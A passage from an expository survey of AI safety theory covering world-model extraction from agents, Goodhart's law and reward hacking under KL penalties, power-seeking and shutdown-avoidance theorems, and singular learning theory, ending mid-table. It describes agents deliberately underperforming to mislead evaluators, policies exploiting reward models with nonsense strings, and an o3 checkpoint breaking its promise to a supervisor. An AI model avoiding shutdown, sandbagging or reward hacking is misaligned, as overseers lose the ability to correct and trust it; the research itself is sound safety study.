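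*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions do alter the environment. The environment stays the same while the goal varies. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can always get from any state to any other. A goal is a chain of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such chains. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent is competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

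Let $T$ be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem shows that the policy alone determines an estimate $\hat T$ with

$$|\hat T-T|\le\sqrt{\frac{2T(1-T)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof again uses the point where the robot's choice switches. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of attempts. The robot can achieve its goal by pressing a red button and then having the door open at most $k$ times in ten attempts, or by pressing a green button and then having it open more than $k$ times in ten. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it should press the button for the more likely result. When $k$ is 6, it presses green, because the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times. When $k$ is 7, it presses red, because the chance of at most seven openings is 62%. The switch shows that the median number of openings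 is seven, so the door opens about 70% of the time. We can learn this from which button the robot presses for each $k$, before it tries the door.

Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one to reach the door and try it and one for the result, so ten attempts plus the button press make a chain of 21. For a perfect agent, the bound then limits the error to 0.145, or to 0.046 with 100 attempts. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate would still reveal the probability to within 0.065 after the same 100 attempts. Halving the bound requires goals about four times as long, though for an optimal agent the error shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/n$.

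Even an optimal agent may reveal nothing about these probabilities if it pursues only immediate goals. If every action has the same effects, every choice is optimal, so any pattern of choices is consistent with any value of $T$.

The bound is also weak for rare events. If an accident has a probability of one in a thousand, a perfect agent with the 201-step goals above might reveal that probability only to within 0.003, three times the probability itself. The agent could succeed at these goals while acting as if the accident never happened. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents to check whether plans are safe. The weak bound limits this use, because rare accidents are often what a safety evaluator most wants to know about.

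Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of random exploration, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.031 with goals of depth 200. Deeper goals didn't reduce the error further, presumably because the remaining errors were in the agents' own knowledge. For agents trained on only 500 steps, the error levelled off at 0.155. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked. All these agents planned with an explicit world model, which the procedure couldn't access. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that an agent already has. It doesn't show that agents acquire one when their designers don't build it in.

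The theorem bears on a dispute in robotics. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representations, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can achieve a wide range of long-term goals without learning a world model, at least implicitly. AIQI, the universal agent that predicts only its own returns, is not a counterexample, because it pursues a single reward and does not accept new goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent sees only in part. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) concerns similar theorems for decisions under uncertainty.

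### How much a single optimal policy reveals

An agent with only one goal reveals much less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out exactly how much. Unlike the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, which concerns information about the current state, their result concerns information about how states change. If the environment $X$ has $n$ states and $m$ actions, and $\Pi$ is its optimal policy, then

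$$I(X;\Pi)=n\log_2 m\ \text{bits}.$$

With 10 states and 4 actions, learning which policy is optimal gives an observer 20 bits of information about the environment. Harwood and colleagues assume that the observer starts out knowing nothing about the transition probabilities and considers all environments equally likely. A policy here assigns one action to each state, so there are $4^{10}$ policies, or about a million. In almost every environment, exactly one of them is optimal. Swapping the effects of any two policies' actions in every state where they differ turns each environment in which one policy is optimal into an environment in which the other is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to about a millionth of what they were, which is 20 bits.

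This number is the same for any reward function that gives some states more reward than others, whether the agent maximises its average reward or its discounted total. But 20 bits is a small part of the information needed to describe the environment, which has 40 pairs of state and action, each with nine free probabilities (the tenth follows from the rest). Specifying all 360 probabilities to the nearest percentage point would take well over a thousand bits. The policy shows which action is best in each state but not where that action leads, so an agent that knew only the policy would have little information to help it pursue a different goal.

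The result applies only to optimal policies that are deterministic and have no memory. It also requires a prior that treats the actions symmetrically, which real observers rarely have. For example, someone who already knows that brakes slow a car learns little about brakes from watching a good driver use them.

### Models in behaviour and models inside the agent

None of these theorems shows that an agent stores a model or consults one. An agent that looked up the right action for every goal and history in a huge table would satisfy Richens and colleagues' theorem. An outsider could calculate the transition probabilities from the table, but the table wouldn't list them and the agent would never use them. A neural network is far too small to hold such a table, so it needs a more compact method. A stored model is an obvious candidate, but the theorem doesn't prove that the network has one.

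Finding evidence that a system stores a world model requires examining its internals. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that its internal activity represented the position on the board. When they altered this representation, its predictions changed to suit the new position, even for positions unlike any in its training data.

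To use such methods, researchers usually train a second program, called a probe, to translate the network's activity into board positions. Richens and colleagues point out that it may then be unclear whether the knowledge lies in the network or the probe. The behavioural method avoids this problem, and also works when a company keeps its network's internals private. But it can miss knowledge that an agent fails to use. An agent with an accurate model and a poor planner would do badly, and its choices would reveal little of what it knows. Both methods also describe the world in variables that the researchers chose, which may not match the agent's own concepts.

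The theorem recovers the probabilities of the real environment, but an evaluator may be more interested in what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure can recover this too, if we assume that the agent is competent by the standards of its own model rather than in the real world. Applied to Levine's delivery drone, the procedure could in principle reveal the mistake in the drone's map.

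### Why behaviour alone cannot fix an agent's goal

That procedure works only if the evaluator knows what the drone is trying to do. A drone that sets a pizza down in traffic might be trying to deliver it using a bad map, or trying to cause a crash using a good one. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot show which explanation of this kind is right. They explain a policy $\pi$ as $\pi=p(R)$, where $R$ is a reward and $p$ is a planner that turns rewards into policies. The planner covers everything between the goal and the behaviour, including false beliefs and bad reasoning.

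For any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner produces $\pi$ when given that reward. The simplest is a planner $p_\pi$ that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. If $\pi$ maximises a reward, it can also be explained by the opposite reward and a planner that always does the worst thing for it, which is why MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a backwards thermostat the maximum score for pursuing 20°C. Watching the drone for longer wouldn't rule out any of these explanations, because $\pi$ already specifies what it would do in every situation.

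Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Running any correct planner on its reward produces $\pi$, so no correct explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of $\pi$ itself. But the planner that ignores its reward is hardly longer than that description. For some constant $c$ that doesn't depend on the policy,

$$K(p,R)\ \ge\ K(\pi)-c\qquad\text{and}\qquad K(p_\pi,0)\ \le\ K(\pi)+c.$$

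The explanation on which the drone has no goal at all is therefore at most $2c$ bits longer than the shortest correct explanation.

An evaluator thus has to assume something about how goals lead to behaviour. Kosoy and Appel's test for agency, for example, favours goals that a program achieves much better than a random policy would. Richens and colleagues describe three problems, each of which finds one of a policy, a goal and a world model from the other two. Planning finds a policy from a goal and a world model. Inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and a world model, though it generally needs the optimal policies for several environments to determine the goal fully. Their own procedure finds a world model from a policy and known goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns an observer who has only the policy.

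The assumption of competence could fail for a system that deliberately underperforms. If the robot at the sticky door always pressed the button for the less likely result, the procedure would indicate that the door almost never opens. An evaluator who could try the door would notice the error, but the procedure would be most useful in environments that people do not understand.

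## Strong optimisation: Goodhart's law and power-seeking

If nobody can determine an AI system's goal exactly, it matters how much harm a slightly wrong goal can do. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people or machines optimise it. Several theorems show when this happens and how badly. The power-seeking theorems are a separate group of results about actions, such as avoiding shutdown, that serve many goals.

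### Choosing the best of 1,024 options

Suppose each option has a true value $V$, but we can see only a proxy $U=V+X$, where $X$ is an error. We pick the option with the highest proxy score out of 1,024, which is 10 bits of optimisation. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the winner's average score is 4.6. Its expected true value follows from

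$$\mathbb E[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\,u=\frac u2,$$

which gives 2.3. Half the apparent gain is real. Choosing from a million options would raise the expected true value to 3.4, so stronger selection still helps.

The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are more common than under any exponential distribution. Suppose the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for $x$ above 1. The largest of 1,024 such errors is typically about 38, while the highest true value among the options is only about 3. The winner is therefore nearly always the option with the largest error. Its expected true value is about 0.08, which falls to 0.003 with a million options.

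*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for selection above a threshold $t$. If the error is independent of the true value $V$ and has a sufficiently heavier tail, $\mathbb E[V\mid U\ge t]$ approaches the average of $V$ as $t$ grows. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and $V$ has no upper limit, this expectation grows without limit.

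Whether the error is independent of the true value matters as much as its tails. In an example from the same paper, a grader makes normally distributed errors with standard deviation 2 on options whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and no errors on the rest. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. But a very high score is much more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large positive error than from an excellent option, so strong selection yields a true value of at most 1.

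Selecting by a proxy can also do worse than picking at random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) studies errors that tend to be larger where the true value is smaller, and in one such case optimising the proxy drives the true value to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a setting where the error has mean zero and the same small variance at every level of true value, yet the expected true value falls without limit as selection gets stronger. It calculates that safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995 between proxy and goal.

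### Why a KL penalty may not help

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict human judgements, then train a language model to score highly on it. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$, so the trained policy maximises

$$\mathbb E_\pi[U]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0).$$

The penalty is supposed to keep the policy among outputs that the reward model can judge accurately. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed, because a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

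A policy can raise its average reward while staying close to the original model by producing extreme outputs very rarely. Suppose the original model's outputs earn a reward above $r$ with probability $1/r^3$. A policy that gives an output with a reward above 1,000 once in 100 answers, and otherwise behaves like the original, raises the average reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the original model is about 0.22 bits. A policy that gives an output with a reward above a million once in 100,000 answers also gains at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.0004 bits. If the original probabilities were $e^{-r}$ instead, which is a light tail, either policy would have a KL divergence of about 14 bits.

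These policies almost always answer normally, so their true value may be no higher than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can raise the expected true value without limit.

The first theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They worry more about a fixed cap on KL divergence, which some developers have used. Once the average reward is large, a policy under such a cap gains more reward by making its rare hacks more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers, so the quality of those answers may drop.

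They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's rewards for random strings. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for 30,000 random strings were heavy-tailed. A search for adversarial inputs found higher rewards, but only on very improbable strings. Using the best of these strings in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and add 19 bits of KL divergence.

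Yet Leo Gao and colleagues had found in 2023 that optimising a reward model too far lowers true performance. If the tails are light, the likely explanation is that errors and true value are not independent. A policy that exploits errors in the reward model may also pick up features people dislike.

### A penalty on extreme outputs

The Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes KL divergence as the limit when its order $\alpha$ approaches 1:

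$$D_\alpha(\pi\Vert\pi_0)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log_2\mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[\Bigl(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Bigr)^{\alpha-1}\Bigr].$$

At higher orders, the divergence gives more weight to outputs that the policy has made much more probable. In the example with probabilities of $1/r^3$, the divergence of order 2 is now larger for rarer and more extreme hacks, at 17 bits for the policy that aims above 1,000 and 27 bits for the one that aims above a million.

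*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a cap on this divergence limits the average proxy reward, though it doesn't guarantee any true value. The theorem covers tails that fall at least as fast as $e^{-r^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$, which includes many heavy tails but not power laws such as $1/r^3$. The paper also finds that choosing the best of $n$ outputs limits the proxy reward, but as the 1,024 options show, the chosen output's true value may be hardly better than average.

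They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as a stand-in for true reward. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of answers. With a KL penalty, the larger model's score rose at first and then collapsed, while the proxy score generally kept rising. With penalties of order 2 to 10, the larger model's score typically rose and levelled off.

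In a second experiment, heavy tails arose without any such transformation. Qwen3-1.7B, a 2025 model, learned to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with strings of tokens that can be nonsense to a human reader. It trained on 5,000 prompts, with eight attempts at each. Under the KL penalty, the attacked model's reward kept rising while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. Under penalties of order 2 and 4, the two scores rose together and then stabilised.

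These results are encouraging, but the judges were reward models rather than people. The experiments also used the same $\beta$ throughout, and a given policy's Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger penalty rather than a better-shaped one.

The way training reaches a policy can also affect true reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines a method that periodically replaces the reference model $\pi_0$ with the current policy. In theory, $k$ rounds of this with penalty $\beta$ have the same best policy as a single round with penalty $\beta/k$. In the experiments, both methods reached roughly the same proxy reward after 1,200 steps, but the resets achieved significantly higher true reward, which analysing the best policy alone cannot explain.

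### Low training error and high regret

A reward model can also be accurate on average but a bad target for optimisation. Suppose a model can give a safe answer, with a true reward of 1, or a dangerous one, with a true reward of 0, and one in 1,000 answers in the reward model's data is dangerous. If the reward model scores safe answers correctly but gives dangerous ones a reward of 2, its average error on the data is 0.002, yet a policy that maximises the learned reward will give the dangerous answer every time.

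Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved a general result of this kind at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They measure a policy by its normalised regret, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes as the shortfall from the best possible value, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible values. The policy in the example has a normalised regret of 1, the maximum. Fluri and colleagues show that however small the average error a reward model is allowed, some data distributions let a model stay within that limit while a policy that is optimal for it has high regret. This can happen whenever a bad policy's behaviour is rare enough in the data. Penalties for moving away from the original model, including KL penalties, do not remove the problem in general.

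If the data distribution is fixed and covers every possible behaviour, a low enough error guarantees low regret. In the example, the dangerous answer can look as good as the safe one only if the average error is at least 0.001. But this threshold shrinks as the bad behaviour becomes rarer in the data, and a language model can produce an enormous number of outputs that will almost never appear in its training data.

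Collecting more data of the same kind is therefore an inefficient remedy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty as adaptivity, because developers estimate the objective from data and then optimise it, which changes the outputs they use the estimate to score. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies how to use a limited number of accurate labels to repair a proxy before optimising it. The resulting regret depends on which outputs receive labels, and the outputs that matter lie along a path between the policy that optimising the proxy would produce and the one that optimising the true reward would produce.

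### One end state or three

The power-seeking theorems concern the structure of the environment rather than errors in the reward. Suppose an agent that maximises its long-run average reward stands at a fork. Going left leads to shutdown, where it stays for ever. Going right leads to a junction, from which it can move to any of three other end states and stay there. If the four end states have independent rewards from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest, so going right is optimal with probability three quarters.

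Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state $s$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a distribution $\mathcal D$ over reward functions $R$, it is

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr],$$

where $V^*_R$ is the best achievable discounted reward. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three. (Empowerment, a measure from information theory, concerns an agent's influence rather than its success at goals.)

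The theorems do not require random rewards. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The highest reward lands on shutdown in 6 of these arrangements and on the right in the other 18. More generally, if one branch contains a copy of the other's options, swapping the rewards of the matching states turns every reward function that favours the smaller branch into one that favours the larger. At least as many arrangements therefore favour the larger branch as favour the smaller.

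In Pac-Man, for example, death leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the usual score. This tendency depends on the agent caring about future rewards. If the agent at the fork cared only about the next state's reward, and those rewards were drawn independently from the same distribution, it would be as likely to go left as right.

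Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with long horizons tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they didn't prove this.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

These theorems assume optimal policies and randomly chosen rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained policies are rarely optimal and that designers do not choose rewards at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not generally optimise reward at all, and calls it an open question whether frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

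*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) relaxes the first assumption by extending some of the results to nearly optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) goes further and replaces optimality with retargetability. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as the rewards, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If there are more ways to redirect it towards the larger set than away from it, most parameter settings lead to the larger set. Even an agent that picked one of the four end states at random would go right three times in four. Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to learned policies in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

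*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* addresses the second assumption. It supposes that training gives the agent a goal at random from the training-compatible set. Rewards for states the agent never visited in training had no effect on its behaviour there, so rearranging them gives another compatible goal. Suppose the agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or move among $n$ unfamiliar states that it can revisit forever. If shutting down is optimal, its one-off reward must exceed the reward of each of those states, because the agent could collect theirs repeatedly. Swapping the shutdown reward with any of the others then means shutdown is no longer optimal. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has $n$ counterparts that do not, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favour avoiding it, or 99% when there are 99 such states.

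The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative, that the agent cares enough about the future, and that it cannot return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. But the assumption that the goal is chosen at random matters most, because training might favour simple goals, or goals that resemble familiar ones, and either could make shutdown much more or less likely than 1 in 100.

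*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) presses this objection. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her isn't lucky to have avoided the opposite values. Adding blackmail and murder to her options increases the number of possible rankings that favour crime, but hardly makes her more likely to commit one. Thorstad expects capable systems to learn human values well enough that the same will be true of them, and reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. However, a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how a system will act. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested usually broke its promise to a supervisor when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

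Another of Thorstad's objections is harder to answer. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the right branch still has three, then by the same counting the agent would choose Dreamland three times in four. Either agents really would go there, in which case the danger has an easy fix, or they would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike. In the second case, the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, and it is unclear why the number outside shutdown should. The theorems therefore depend on which states one treats as different enough to have separate rewards.

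Thorstad also points out that power in Turner and colleagues' sense is far from domination. An agent that wants to save whales gains power by putting itself in a better position to save them. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few people rob banks to get it, because they have other goals too. To establish a catastrophic risk, one would have to show that agents will want power enough to disempower humanity to get it.

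*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds an important truth in the claim that power serves many goals, but argues that the claim is more predictive of behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The power-seeking theorems are best read as an argument about the burden of proof. They show that an objective written without shutdown in mind may well favour avoiding shutdown, but they do not give the probability that a particular system will try to do so.

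### Choosing objectives and limiting optimisation

One response to Goodhart's law is to cap the reward, which rules out infinite gains from rare hacks. Kwa and colleagues note that this can create a new error. Profits from trading shares are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A cap suits goals for which extreme scores are a sign of error.

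The proof for trained agents relies on the agent never having encountered shutdown in training, which leaves the reward for shutdown unconstrained. This suggests that developers could include shutdown in training and reward the agent for accepting it. Doing so removes many of the goals that favour resistance, though the agent could still learn to accept shutdown only in situations that resemble training.

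*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues from the tail results for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. A satisficer, which limits optimisation by picking at random among options that score above a threshold, gains nothing when errors are heavy-tailed and the threshold is high, by Kwa and colleagues' threshold theorem. Weaker optimisation may not prevent power-seeking either, because agents can be retargetable without being optimal. A limit is more useful if it depends on evidence that the proxy still works, such as fresh human judgements of the policy's current outputs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, stopping when the second reward model's score began to fall would have avoided the collapse.

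How much is at stake depends on what happens when the true gain vanishes. A language model that does no better than its original version has wasted some computing power. An agent that reshapes the world is different, because a typical arrangement of the world is much worse for people than the one they have built. Marklund and colleagues therefore compare an agent with two reference values. The baseline value $V^\varnothing$ is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value $V^\perp$ is what they would get from a simple course of events unrelated to their preferences. In the game Minecraft, this might be a random jumble of blocks where a city had stood. An agent's performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, between 0 and 1, if

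$$V\le\eta V^\perp+(1-\eta)V^\varnothing.$$

In the worked example, a small grid in which people gradually move towards a state they like, the baseline value is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half the benefit of human activity. Regret alone would not reveal this, because it cannot show whether people would have been better off without the agent.

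## Singular learning theory: which policies training selects

The proof that most goals compatible with training give an agent reason to avoid shutdown assumes that training picks one of those goals at random. Real training probably favours some over others. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, predicts which solutions a Bayesian learner will favour when many fit the data about equally well. In 2026, researchers at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, and the University of Oxford extended the theory from prediction to reinforcement learning.

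### What PAC and VC bounds guarantee

Classical statistical learning theory asks whether a rule that did well in training will do well on new examples. Its guarantees are called PAC bounds, for "probably approximately correct", a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set $\mathcal H$ of rules after seeing $n$ independent examples. For one rule fixed in advance, the chance that its error rate on the examples differs from its true error rate by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Multiplying by the number of rules covers them all at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule $h$ therefore satisfies

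$$|\mathrm{err}(h)-\mathrm{err}_n(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\mathrm{err}_n$ is the error rate on the examples. With a million rules and 10,000 examples, there is a 95% chance that every rule's true error is within 3 percentage points of its training error.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had already dealt with infinite sets of rules. The VC dimension $d$ of a set is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for rules of the form "yes above this threshold", and 3 for straight lines that divide a plane. The gap between training error and true error is at most $\sqrt{d\ln(n/d)/n}$, up to a constant factor, so the learner needs many more examples than $d$.

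Neural networks rarely have that many. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that standard image networks could memorise random labels for 50,000 pictures. When trained on the true labels, the same networks learned rules that worked on new pictures. A bound that applies equally to every function the network can compute cannot explain the difference.

Even a tight bound would not show which solution training finds. In Langosco and colleagues' video game, "reach the coin" and "run to the end" both earn a perfect score in training, so both have the same guarantee. That guarantee covers only new levels from the same source as the training levels, so it doesn't apply when someone moves the coin, which is the only time the two policies behave differently.

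### Flat directions and the local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory compares solutions by how precisely training must set the network's weights to obtain them. Near a local minimum $w_0$ of the loss, the weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss at $w_0$ occupy some volume. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC).

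| Loss near the best point, for two weights $a$ and $b$ | Weights within $\varepsilon$ of the best | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| $a^2+b^2$ | A disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 |
| $a^2$ | A strip of width $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 1/2 |
| $a^4$ | A strip of width $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |

If we reduce the permitted error by a factor of 100, the disc shrinks by a factor of 100 and the first strip by a factor of only 10. Each halving of the permitted error requires $\lambda$ more bits of precision in the weights. A solution with a low LLC is simple in this sense.

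In an ordinary ("regular") statistical model with $d$ parameters, the loss rises in every direction away from the best point, as in the disc, and the LLC is always $d/2$. Neural networks are singular, which means that some changes to the weights don't change the output. For example, a network that computes $abx$ from an input $x$, when the right answer is always 0, has a loss proportional to $a^2b^2$. The loss is 0 whenever either weight is 0, so the best weights form a cross rather than a point, and the LLC is 1/2. Solutions in the same network can have different LLCs, so they can differ in simplicity even though they have the same number of weights.

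Watanabe's free energy formula shows how this affects a Bayesian learner. Such a learner starts with a prior $\phi$ over weights, and after $n$ examples the total weight it gives to a region $U$ is proportional to

$$Z_n(U)=\int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\phi(w)\,dw,$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the examples, measured as surprise. The statistical free energy of the region is $F_n(U)=-\ln Z_n(U)$, so a lower free energy means a higher probability. (Physics and active inference use the term for other quantities.) Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ contribute almost nothing to the integral. The rest occupy a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, which gives

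$$F_n(U)\approx nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\ln n.$$

The formula penalises poor accuracy by $n$ times the loss and complexity by only $\lambda\ln n$. Like the universal prior, it favours simple hypotheses, but it measures simplicity by the volume of weights instead of program length.

### From rewards to a posterior over policies

Bayes's rule needs to know how probable the data are under each hypothesis, and a reward isn't a probability. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, get round this with a principle that they trace to Rudolf Kalman and Emanuel Todorov:

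$$\text{probability}\propto e^{-\text{cost}}.$$

Wentworth's identity for utility functions makes the same exchange. Here the cost $g(\tau)$ of a run $\tau$ is its shortfall from the best expected return from the same starting state. A policy's average cost is its regret $G(w)$, where $w$ stands for the weights of the network that computes the policy. The posterior over policies after $n$ runs is then

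$$p(w\mid D_n)=\frac1Z\,e^{-nG_n(w)}\phi(w),$$

where $D_n$ is the record of runs, $G_n$ estimates regret from it, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The estimate takes some care, because the runs usually come from earlier versions of the learner and not from the policy under consideration. Elliott and colleagues therefore weight each run by how much likelier the candidate policy would have made it:

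$$G_n(w)=\frac{k_1\,g(\tau_1)+\dots+k_n\,g(\tau_n)}{n},\qquad k_i=q_w(\tau_i)\,/\,q_{w_i}(\tau_i).$$

Here $k_i$ is the weight given to run $i$, $q_w(\tau)$ is the probability of run $\tau$ under policy $w$, and $w_i$ is the policy that produced run $i$. Suppose a run consists of two left turns. If the old policy took each with probability 0.5 and the candidate would take each with probability 0.8, the run counts $0.64/0.25=2.56$ times. The environment's probabilities appear in both the numerator and denominator and cancel, so the learner doesn't need them.

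The general version of the theory has a constant $\beta$ that sets how strongly differences in reward affect the posterior probabilities of policies. Its value is a matter of choice. Doubling every reward leaves preferences between policies unchanged, but it doubles every regret and so changes the posterior.

The main theorem carries Watanabe's formula over to this posterior. For a small region $U$ around a local minimum $w_0$ of regret,

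$$F_n(U)=nG_n(w_0)+\lambda\ln n+o_P(\ln n),$$

where the last term stands for random fluctuations and other contributions that grow more slowly than $\ln n$. The LLC now describes the geometry of regret. The proof mostly follows Watanabe's, with changes to allow for runs that come from different policies.

The theorem requires that no run can earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds in a deterministic environment if the network can represent an optimal policy, but it fails when returns depend on luck. If the best policy bets on a coin and expects to win 0.5, a lucky run earns 1 and has a cost of −0.5. At a local minimum that isn't optimal, the theorem also requires a condition on the variance of the estimates, which must be verified for each case. This gap is awkward because the theory's most interesting claim is that a learner can settle on suboptimal policies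 for a while.

### When the simpler policy wins

Suppose policy A has a regret of 0.1 and an LLC of 2, and policy B has a regret of 0 and an LLC of 7. To leading order, A's free energy is $0.1n+2\ln n$ and B's is $7\ln n$. They are equal when

$$\frac{n}{\ln n}=\frac{7-2}{0.1}=50,$$

which gives about 282 runs.

| Runs seen | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.2 | 32.2 | 450,000 to 1 for A |
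| 200 | 30.6 | 37.1 | 660 to 1 for A |
| 250 | 36.0 | 38.7 | 14 to 1 for A |
| 282 | 39.5 | 39.5 | Even |
| 320 | 43.5 | 40.4 | 24 to 1 for B |
| 400 | 52.0 | 41.9 | 23,000 to 1 for B |

After 100 runs, B's advantage in accuracy is a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. But A's region is larger by a factor of $100^5$, or 10 billion, so the learner still strongly favours A. Each further run multiplies B's advantage in accuracy by the same factor, but multiplies A's advantage in volume by a smaller and smaller one, so the learner eventually switches to B. The switch is quite sudden because free energy is logarithmic, and small differences in it mean large differences in odds. Elliott and colleagues call such a change a Bayesian phase transition.

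The exact number depends on terms the calculation leaves out. If the prior favoured B's region by a further factor of 1,000, the crossover would come at about 194 runs. A different prior could delay it or remove it.

### A mouse that learned to find cheese in three phases

The theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. Elliott and colleagues tested whether ordinary deep reinforcement learning does the same. They used an 11-by-11 grid with a mouse and a piece of cheese. The mouse earns $\gamma^{T-1}$ if it reaches the cheese on move $T$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so shorter routes earn more. The cheese is at a random position in a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest.

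With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\gamma=0.98$, training typically went through three phases, with long plateaus and rapid changes between them. The table shows the LLC estimates for 25 training runs.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is | 28 | 6 |
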